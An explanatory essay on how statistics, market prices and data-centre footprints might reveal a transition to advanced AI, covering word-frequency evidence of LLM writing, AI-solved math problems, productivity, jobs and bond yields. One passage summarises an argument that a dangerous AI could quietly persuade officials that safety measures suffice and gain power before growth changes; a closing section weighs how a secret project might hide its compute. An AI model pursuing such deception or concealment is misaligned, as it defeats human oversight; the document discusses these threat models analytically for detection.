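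The formula also assumes that each day's departure from the average is independent of the day before, but in real data a busy day on a website often follows another busy day. Bourazas gives an example in which half of each day's departure carries over to the next. A one-sided CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations then gives one every 38. If the 10,000 series behaved like this, the observer would face more than 100 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold would also help less than the formula suggests, because ordinary persistence can make the total large. The usual remedy is to predict each day from the days before it and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

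An observer can do better by combining series, since a transition to advanced AI would presumably affect many of them at once. Suppose all 10,000 rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, far too little to see in any one of them. If they vary independently, their average is 100 times steadier than a single series, so the rise is ten standard deviations of that average and is obvious within a day. But series rarely vary independently, because holidays, storms and recessions move thousands of them together. With a correlation of only 0.01 between each pair, the same rise is only about one standard deviation of the average, and the observer must again wait about ten days. The observer must also know in advance which series should go up and which should go down, or the changes will cancel out.

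### A baseline that follows the change

Analysts usually update their baselines because populations grow, prices rise and habits change. If the change they are looking for is slow, updating can hide it.

Suppose that, in the district with 100 deaths a week, something raises the weekly average by one each year. One analyst keeps the original baseline of 100, while another uses the average of the previous five years.

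| Year | Average weekly deaths | Excess over fixed baseline | Five-year baseline | Excess over five-year baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 103 | 3 | 100.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 105 | 5 | 102 | 3 |
| 10 | 110 | 10 | 107 | 3 |
| 20 | 120 | 20 | 117 | 3 |

The second analyst's average excess never goes above 3. Since *k* is 5, the running total tends to fall back to zero, and any alarm looks like one of the occasional false ones. After 20 years, deaths are 20% higher and this analyst has found nothing, whereas the first analyst would probably have had an alarm by about the sixth year. A third analyst who extended the recent trend in a straight line would do worst, because the line would eventually match the rise exactly and the excess would be zero.

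Karpathy expects AI to blend into the existing growth curve, and it could blend into statistical forecasts in a similar way. If AI adds slightly more to growth each year, forecasters who keep refitting their models to recent data will come to expect what it adds.

A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness. If the district's population grew older over 20 years, deaths would rise above the baseline without anything unusual happening. The 2020 and 2021 mortality study could safely use a fixed baseline of 2015 to 2019, which excluded the pandemic, because it only had to project two years ahead. For a longer change, an observer could keep both kinds of baseline and investigate when they diverge. The divergence would preserve the evidence that something had changed, though it would not show whether the cause was AI or an ageing population.

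### Words in medical papers

AI has already produced a very clear anomaly in one large public dataset. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of excess mortality to words. They collected 15.1 million English-language abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and indexed by PubMed, a biomedical research database, and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each of 26,657 words.

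The 2024 baseline for each word extends the line through its frequencies in 2021 and 2022. For example, a word found in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.1% in 2022 would be expected in 2.3% in 2024. The baseline leaves out 2023 because authors might already have been using ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected in 2024. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which suggests that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had altered at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues combined many such words and estimated that LLMs had altered at least 13.5% of abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year. They got almost the same estimate from a set of 291 rare words and a separate set of ten common ones.

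Because languages change anyway, Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on every year from 2013. The excess words included "ebola" in 2015 and "zika" in 2017, which is good evidence that the method finds real events. In 2021, at the height of the pandemic, 190 words passed the threshold, compared with 454 in 2024. Nearly all the pandemic's excess words were about its subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", whereas nearly all those of 2024 were matters of style, and two thirds of these were verbs. A new disease gives researchers new things to write about, but very little other than a shared writing tool would make researchers in unrelated fields start to "delve" in the same year. The likelihood ratio is therefore high, even though Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate one cause from another. For example, some researchers may have picked up the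 words from reading AI-written text.

A newer study by three researchers, two of whom had worked on the first, found that the original method had missed most of the effect. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that many abstracts would contain a marker word whoever wrote them. They expected "these" in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 and found it in 50%. The gap is 17 points. But if an LLM edits an abstract that would have contained "these" anyway, the count does not change. Only the other 67% could have gained the word, so the correct minimum is:

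(observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = 0.17 ÷ 0.67 = 25%

This is still a minimum, because an LLM does not add the word "these" to every text it edits. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore chose a set of words large enough that almost any text edited by an LLM would contain at least one of them. In simulations where they knew the right answer, their estimate was always within two percentage points of it.

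They applied the method to nearly 1.2 million full papers. By December 2025, 89% showed signs of LLM-assisted writing. For abstracts alone, the estimate was 31% in 2024 and 68% by the end of 2025. The earlier study by Kobak and colleagues had put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5%, though for a larger collection of papers. It suggested that the true share might be above 30%, which fits the later estimate.

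The baseline for these figures is a line fitted to data from 2018 to 2022 and extended by three years. Holzwarth and colleagues say that extending the line becomes harder to justify as time passes. Human authors may also copy the style of LLMs or deliberately avoid it. The results still agree fairly well with surveys, including one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025 in which more than 70% of researchers said they used LLMs to help them write.

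If 89% is roughly right, a profession known for caution adopted a new tool almost completely in three years. This counts against the view that AI always spreads slowly, but it is an easy case because an author can use a chatbot without asking an employer or a regulator. The figures also don't measure how much work the AI did, since a paper could count even if a chatbot had only tidied one paragraph. In passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLMs in 68% of Discussion sections but only 32% of Methods sections, where authors describe what they did. The anomaly is therefore strong evidence that researchers use AI to write, but weak evidence about whether AI can do research.

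### Open problems in mathematics

Evidence of research ability comes from a much smaller dataset. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record was four in a year.

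That total implies a normal rate of less than one a year. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives a similar, independent estimate. It found that conjectures listed on Wikipedia had a half-life of about 100 years, so half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, about 0.7 of every 100 open problems would be resolved each year, or 0.35 in six months. The actual number was about 90 times higher. AI Impacts warns that its list is biased towards problems that people remember, but no plausible correction would account for a difference of this size.

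A much more generous baseline gives the same result. If four solutions a year were typical and they arrived independently, the chance of 32 or more in six months would be about 2 in 10^27. This number should not be taken literally, because the solutions did not arrive independently. One breakthrough can lead to solutions to several problems. For example, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an AI proof, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, that depends on two other new results from the same release. Even so, the increase is large enough to detect without CUSUM.

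Records of when problems were solved are less reliable than the total number solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier and were only rediscovered or checked in that period. Someone counting these changes would have mistaken some better record-keeping for faster mathematics. This is less likely to affect the 100 most-discussed problems, since their solutions rarely go unnoticed.

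The date when a change appears in the data also depends on when a company decides to publish. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that it had tried about 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a cost they estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. An outside observer would have seen hundreds of results appear at once, although the model had not become capable overnight. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude models that Anthropic was using internally. The proof was evidence of a model that the public could not use, and outsiders saw it because the people involved chose to publish.

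Luck or a clever new method from a human could have explained a few extra solutions, but they could not plausibly explain 32. The count is therefore overwhelming evidence that AI can do original mathematics, though not that it can do most other work.

The words and the theorems stand out because both series had long been stable, people had recorded them publicly for other purposes, and few other causes could have moved either so far. Most quantities that matter more to ordinary people, such as employment, also have public records, but they lack a long, stable history, and many other causes could move them as far.

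### Signs before an abrupt change

All these methods detect a change after it has begun, but some ecologists have looked for signs that an abrupt change is about to happen. Marten Scheffer and colleagues set out the idea in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), which covers systems such as lakes, fisheries and climates that can suddenly shift from one state to another.

A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when nudged. If the bowl gradually becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return, and eventually a small nudge sends it over the edge. An observer who could see only the ball might notice it recovering more slowly. Because each nudge would still be affecting the ball when the next one came, the ball would also wander more widely, and its position at one moment would be more like its position the moment before. Statisticians measure these two effects as variance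 and autocorrelation.

In a simple model, if a system loses half of any disturbance each week, the variance of its position is 1.33 times the variance of the weekly shocks. If it loses only a tenth each week, the variance of its position is 5.3 times that of the shocks, even though the shocks are no larger. In principle, an observer could therefore use rising variance to see a collapse coming without knowing its cause.

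Ecologists often test these indicators on past collapses, where they often seem to work well. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that this kind of test is biased. They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but occasionally collapsed by chance. They then selected the runs that had collapsed and measured the trends in variance and autocorrelation beforehand. The warning signs appeared in these runs too. A system collapses by chance when a series of shocks pushes it a long way in one direction, so just before the collapse it looks very much like a system that is slow to recover.

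The title refers to the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to treat the chance of seeing the evidence if the defendant is innocent as the chance that the defendant is innocent. Suppose variance rose before 80 of 100 known collapses, but also rose in 40 of 100 similar systems that never collapsed. The likelihood ratio would be only 2. A study that looked only at collapses would miss the false alarms, so rising variance could seem a more reliable warning than it is.

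A system that is losing its ability to recover should still show these signs, so the objection does not refute the theory. But it does mean that researchers should test the indicators on systems chosen before the outcome was known. Even then, some collapses may occur without these signs, as Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham argued in 2010 about abrupt shifts in ecological systems.

The problem of selection is worse for AI because there is no earlier transition to advanced AI to test anything on. Historians could look for rising variance before the Industrial Revolution, but they would be choosing that period because they knew what came next. It is also doubtful that the theory applies. A lake tips when it can no longer recover from disturbances, whereas a new technology can transform an economy whose ability to recover has not weakened. Hiring might become more volatile as firms experimented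 with AI, but pandemics and sharp changes in interest rates have the same effect. Hiring might also stay steady while AI took over more of the work.

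## What economic statistics and market prices would show

Public records of growth, productivity and employment go back decades, and a transition to advanced AI would presumably change all three eventually. But AI affects these figures only through several intermediate steps, and its effects can shrink or disappear at each one. Market prices might respond sooner, since investors who expect a transition can act on that belief before it happens.

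### How a capability becomes a number

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces. Statisticians divide spending by a measure of prices to find out how much output has really grown. Productivity is output per hour of work. For AI to change either figure, firms have to adopt it and reorganise around it. Their output, staffing or prices then have to change, and statisticians have to measure that change correctly.

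Suppose a small accountancy firm prepares 1,000 family tax returns a year at $400 each, and AI halves the time that each one takes. The effect on the accounts depends on what people do next:

- The firm keeps its staff, finds new customers and prepares 2,000 returns. Output and productivity both double.
- The firm finds no new customers and dismisses half its staff. Productivity doubles, but output stays the same.
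- The families leave the firm and prepare their own returns with a chatbot they already pay for. Output worth $400,000 disappears from the accounts, although every family still has a tax return.

In the third case, the families would spend the money they saved on something else and the accountants might find other work, so GDP should recover. But it would still omit the thousand tax returns that AI helped to prepare.

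GDP leaves out most of the value of free services because people pay nothing to use them. In surveys that Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published in 2019, the median American wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. Statisticians can also easily miss improvements in quality. If a lawyer charges the same fee as last year but AI has made the advice more thorough, real output has risen, but statisticians would need a way to grade legal advice to detect the increase.

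Improvements in research inside AI companies would be particularly hard to see in GDP, because national accountants generally value the research and software a company produces for its own use at what they cost to produce. If an AI company got ten times as much research out of the same budget, GDP would not reflect the improvement. The early stages of an intelligence explosion might appear in the accounts only as spending on chips and salaries.

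The effects of computers took a long time to appear in economic statistics. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth picked up sharply only after 1995, and the faster growth lasted about a decade.

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed an explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a new technology has to retrain staff, redesign its procedures and clean up its data. Accountants count the hours this takes as a cost but mostly do not count the results as an investment. If a firm of 100 people moves ten of them onto reorganisation for two years, its output and measured productivity both fall by a tenth, even though it is building something valuable. When the new procedures start to work, output jumps, and productivity then looks higher than it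 really is because the accounts left out the earlier investment. On a graph, the dip and the rise form a J. They estimate that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would make American productivity (measured relative to both labour and capital) 15.9% higher than the official figures by the end of 2017.

Flat productivity could therefore mean that firms are adopting AI quickly or that they are hardly using it.

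Spending on AI appears in GDP much sooner than work done by AI. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Some of this investment adds nothing to GDP, because accountants subtract imported chips. Investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3% as data centres competed with home building. The boom is good evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable, but it would look the same for a few years if they were wrong.

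### How long faster growth takes to show

Even if statisticians measured everything correctly, growth varies from year to year for ordinary reasons such as recessions and oil prices. Suppose it averages 2% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is close to the American experience since the Second World War. An analyst wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and that detects a real rise 80% of the time. The test needs this many years of data:

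years = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 2 ÷ rise)²

The first two numbers are the standard deviations that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise of one point, the formula gives 4.97², or about 25 years.

| Average growth rises from 2% to | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 99 |
| 3% | 25 |
| 4% | 7 |
| 7% | 1 |
| 12% | 1 |

Growth of 12% would be five standard deviations above the old average, so the change would be obvious without a statistical test. But a rise to 3% could take a generation to confirm, even though it would make the economy about 28% larger after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. The formula also underestimates the time needed, because it assumes that the analyst knows the exact old average and when the change began. CUSUM, with the settings described earlier, does not need a starting date but would take about 38 years to detect the same rise.

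Quarterly figures arrive sooner but are noisier. American economic growth rose from an annual rate of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 4% in the second, then fell to 0.2% by the end of the year (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

Some of the effects forecast for AI are too small to detect in this way. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and about a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. Under the table's assumptions, an observer would need about a century of growth figures to confirm a growth effect of that size.

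### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that might appear before growth took off. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he built a model in which better information technology makes growth accelerate without limit, and compared its predictions with American data.

The model depends on how easily firms can replace workers with capital, which here means machines and software. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is 1.25, a 1% fall in the cost of capital relative to labour leads firms to use 1.25% more capital per worker. When the elasticity is above 1, firms buy so much more of the cheaper input that its share of total spending rises. *Failed Singularity Model*, a summary by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year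 and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes, because the fast-improving part of the economy becomes a growing share of the whole.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model:

| Quantity | Prediction as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | It had slowed |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | It was rising by about half a point a year |
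| Price of capital goods | Falls faster and faster | Outside computing, it was falling slowly |
| Capital compared with output | Rises | It was falling slowly |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rises towards 100% | It was rising, but was more than a century from dominance |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | It had slowed |

Hanson counts four of the six predictions as failures because the data pointed in the opposite direction. The two that succeeded implied that a singularity was about a century away.

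The tests are more informative than growth alone because a cheap and powerful substitute for labour should affect all six quantities, whereas a recession or a change in taxes might move only one or two. The tests' main weakness is that Nordhaus had to extend trends from a time when software could do very little of what office workers do. If AI suddenly became much better at replacing people, the elasticity would rise, and a century-long projection based on the old value would no longer hold.

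Newer figures make the results less one-sided. In *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If that share fell by half a point a year, as in Nordhaus's projection, it would take about 105 years to reach zero. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, so it no longer clearly fails his first test. Wages still fail, because real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, much less than productivity.

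Someone expecting AI to replace workers would predict a record low for the labour share. But the share was already falling when Nordhaus wrote, before AI could have had much effect on it.

### Growth and productivity in late 2026

*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. The 0.9-point revision is almost as large as the change in growth that takes 25 years to detect.

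Productivity rose even faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated the rate at 3.6%. Output grew while hours of work did not change, as an observer would expect if AI were doing more of the work.

The increase over the whole year was less dramatic, with productivity 2.4% higher than a year earlier (the bureau's preliminary estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower). Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since 2019, barely above the 2.2% average since 1947. If productivity growth varied as much as GDP growth in the example, it would take almost 40 years to confirm the improvement on the 2007–2019 average. The economics newsletter The Overshoot concluded in 2026 that excitement about productivity rested more on expectations than on hard data. The third quarter weakens that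 conclusion a little, but one strong quarter is ordinary variation.

The figures for corporations outside finance look more unusual. Their productivity rose by 5.0% over the year, and their profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%. Either productivity did much worse in the rest of the economy, or later revisions will bring the productivity figures closer together. In manufacturing, productivity fell by 0.1%.

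These figures nearly rule out AI already causing growth of 10% or more. They are very weak evidence against AI adding half a percentage point to growth, or against the existence of much more capable systems that firms are not yet using. Mathematicians saw decades' worth of open problems solved in the six months before these figures appeared, but an economist looking only at GDP would have had no reason to suspect it.

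### Jobs

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0%, because the labour force shrank by 178,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the totals for the previous two months, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also reports.

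A report like this could easily be mistaken for a sign of AI. But Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, called it "awesomely strong", on the grounds that nearly everyone who wanted a job already had one. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes another economist, Dean Baker, on the three-month average, which was a gain of 47,000 jobs a month. With almost no net immigration, he says, that is enough by most estimates to keep unemployment from rising.

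The low unemployment rate supports Weinberg and Baker's view. If AI had displaced large numbers of workers, many of them should be looking for new jobs and so be counted as unemployed. But some might have given up looking and left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Total employment is a poor test because immigration and retirement can change it as much as AI can.

Researchers have looked for groups that AI should affect first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company, to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could plausibly do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell by 16% relative to the least exposed. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

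Several details point towards AI. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. It remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms, and when they excluded jobs that can be done from home. They also controlled for shocks to each firm, so companies shrinking for unrelated reasons should not have produced the result.

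*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* was revised in August 2026. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the new version, reports that the employment gap between young people in exposed occupations and those in other occupations grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 on a comparable measure. Because the gap is relative, this does not mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs. If employment fell from 100 to 90 in exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 111 in the others, the gap would be 19%, and about half of it would come from growth in the other occupations. Firms seem to have created the gap mostly by hiring fewer beginners rather than by dismissing people.

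The revision adds several reasons for caution. The gap narrows when the researchers account for education, and part of it predates the wide use of generative AI. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. After the researchers improved their data processing, the results that control for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of statistical model.

By contrast, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from the Brookings Institution and the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no discernible disruption. It compared how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole workforce had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed in the periods after computers and the internet arrived. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in those periods, and the change had started before ChatGPT.

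Both studies could be right, because a large change in a small group hardly affects the whole. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce and their numbers fell by a fifth, the loss would be only 0.4% of the workforce.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is harder to reconcile with a serious effect on young people. It examines unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, using the government's monthly household survey. Fairlie and Wu chose the summer because many graduates first look for work then, and they thought 2026 might be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough to matter. Unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job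 but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, ADP's records would show one fewer worker in an exposed occupation, but the household survey would still count the graduate as employed. AI could therefore be making young people's careers worse without putting them out of work. The household survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

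The gap in ADP's data is real and has kept growing, but its cause remains uncertain. American interest rates rose steeply in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring in many of the same occupations. But neither would be expected to keep widening the gap in 2026 unless firms took years to adjust, so both explanations should become less plausible with time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, reports that Brynjolfsson is working with ADP on a live dashboard of entry-level work. The dashboard should show changes in the gap sooner, though faster data alone can't establish the cause.

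### Whether the decisive events would come first

An observer who waited for economic growth to change might wait too long. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in a 2020 essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, matters most. AI's abilities would affect growth and also bring about the point of no return, but the two might depend on different abilities and follow after different delays. He thought there was a good chance that the point of no return would come first, perhaps by years.

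Kokotajlo gave several ways this could happen. AI would have to do millions of jobs more cheaply than people to speed up the world economy, but one very capable system might be enough to become the power behind a political faction, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI with dangerous aims might not need power for some time. It could help persuade officials that the existing safety measures were adequate, which many respected people would already be telling them. Rival governments might also keep their best AI secret, so that it never became a product.

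European conquest is a historical precedent for a shift in power that output statistics may not reveal. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was already too late for many other societies to reverse this. Yet world output was apparently still on the path it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth became rapid only around 1850.

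A reader commenting on another copy of the essay questioned how flat the figures were, noting that the world's population was already growing at 0.18% a year by 1700, about twice an earlier rate. The reader also argued for looking at individual countries. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country would be a better guide than world output, because growth should speed up there first, but he thought most of his argument still held. The population figures come from modern reconstructions, so nobody in 1700 could have consulted them.

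The best reply to Kokotajlo comes from Paul Christiano's view that before anyone builds an AI that could seize control, somebody will probably have built a slightly weaker one, which companies will have strong reasons to sell. Christiano therefore expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which would be unmistakable in the first year. If he is right, growth figures would give several years of warning.

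That reply works only if firms can adopt the weaker systems quickly. In Kokotajlo's scenario, deployment takes years but a dangerous AI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents, and growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. The events of 2026 fit his scenario somewhat better, since AI made extraordinary progress in mathematics while economic growth stayed ordinary. But nothing so far shows that AI could gain political or military power before it changes the economy, and Kokotajlo himself said his arguments were not conclusive. Rapid growth would be strong evidence of a transition, but its absence is only weak evidence against one.

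### What interest rates might reveal

Investors can react to a transition years before it affects output. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this fact in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), an essay named after the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect the information available to investors. A longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the argument. They consider AI that would either raise world growth above 30% a year or cause human extinction, and reason as follows:

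1. People prefer fairly steady consumption to poverty now and luxury later.
2. If they expect to be much richer in 20 years, an extra dollar will be worth less to them then than it is now. They will want to save less and borrow more.
3. If they expect to be dead in 20 years, they will also have little reason to save.
4. Either way, there will be fewer lenders and more borrowers, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) will rise.
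5. Low long-term real rates therefore mean that investors do not expect either outcome soon.

A standard formula expresses the first four steps:

real interest rate = impatience + *γ* × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, *γ* of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If growth were 30%, it would be 31%.

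But investors are unlikely to be certain. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that, by the time a 30-year bond pays out, AI will have caused either extinction or such abundance that an extra dollar is worthless. The bond is useful to them in only 80% of cases, so its price falls by a fifth. Over 30 years, that adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the annual interest rate. A 50% chance adds about 2.3 points. Central banks and government borrowing can move rates by similar amounts, so near-certainty about AI would be much easier to detect from interest rates than serious concern.

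Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, using prices of inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. They considered share prices less useful, because hopes of growth and fears of extinction would push them in opposite directions.

Rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, and they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. An investor who was sure that markets were wrong could bet against long-term bonds and profit when other investors changed their minds, but would lose money if that took too long. In a Mercatus Center interview (2026) recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates had not reflected Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

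It is also uncertain whether advanced AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) presents the objection that the effect depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If people expect more of what they already buy, they have less reason to save, and rates would rise. But if they expect things that nobody can buy today, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, they might save more now to afford them later, and rates would fall.

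In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi compared bond yields (the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices) before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas the simple argument predicts that signs of rapid progress should raise them.

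To check whether this could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates would produce a movement this large about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time and kept the release dates fixed, gave 8%. With 30 days on each side, the figures were 13% and 15%. The evidence for an effect is moderate.

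Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected general AI to arrive sooner. Around the other 13, yields changed less, and the change was not statistically significant. This makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI rather than to unrelated news.

On the standard theory, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely. The fall in yields after the average release would correspond to a drop of 0.049 points in expected annual growth, with *γ* set at 2, or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Neither is an obvious reaction to an impressive new model, and other economists have proposed explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields.

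If AI enriches people who own shares while threatening everyone else's wages, many households will expect to be poorer and will buy bonds as safe savings, pushing yields down. In a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The paper's abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

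The other explanation is that faster growth makes government debt safer. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that tax revenue depends heavily on growth, while government spending hardly does. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion, and that yields would fall by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced this in. In an earlier sample of 17 releases, ten-year yields actually fell by about 0.09 points over 15 days. The argument assumes that Congress would not spend the windfall on tax cuts, the way it spent the surpluses of the late 1990s.

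*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's work, reports that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone could download. This complicates all of the accounts above. An explanation based only on how fast AI is improving would not predict opposite reactions, though one based on who receives the profits might.

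Investors seem to respond to AI, but economists cannot yet say whether a transition would raise or lower interest rates, so for now the level of rates has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The timing of rate movements may be more useful. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a model's release, perhaps because some outside experts already had access to it. Bond prices might therefore contain some information about systems the public has not yet seen, although an observer could not have picked out those movements without knowing the release dates.

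## What chips, electricity and data centres would reveal about a secret project

Bond prices reflect only what investors believe about AI, while the machines that run it are easier to observe. Advanced AI needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, which turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. These chips need a power supply big enough for a factory and cooling equipment, most of which stands outdoors. Anyone building advanced AI in secret would have to hide all this or pass it off as something else.

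Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia accelerator. Suppose a secret project has 100,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts their power draw at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. Efficient cooling raises this to about 1.4 kilowatts:

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140,000 kW = 140 MW

Less efficient cooling could push the total to about 180 MW. For comparison, an aluminium smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so 140 MW would run a small smelter producing about 88,000 tonnes a year.

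Such a project would be modest by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100 chips and draws 1,246 MW, excluding cooling. In late November 2026, the 99 sites on the group's list had a combined capacity of 20,400 MW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand of 11,000 MW, although data centres typically use only 60–80% of their capacity.

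A secret project would also be easier to find if it could get only Huawei's chips, because it would need about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing power. Colossus 2 needs about 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling. The figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips, work out at 2.1 kilowatts.

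### Satellite and thermal images

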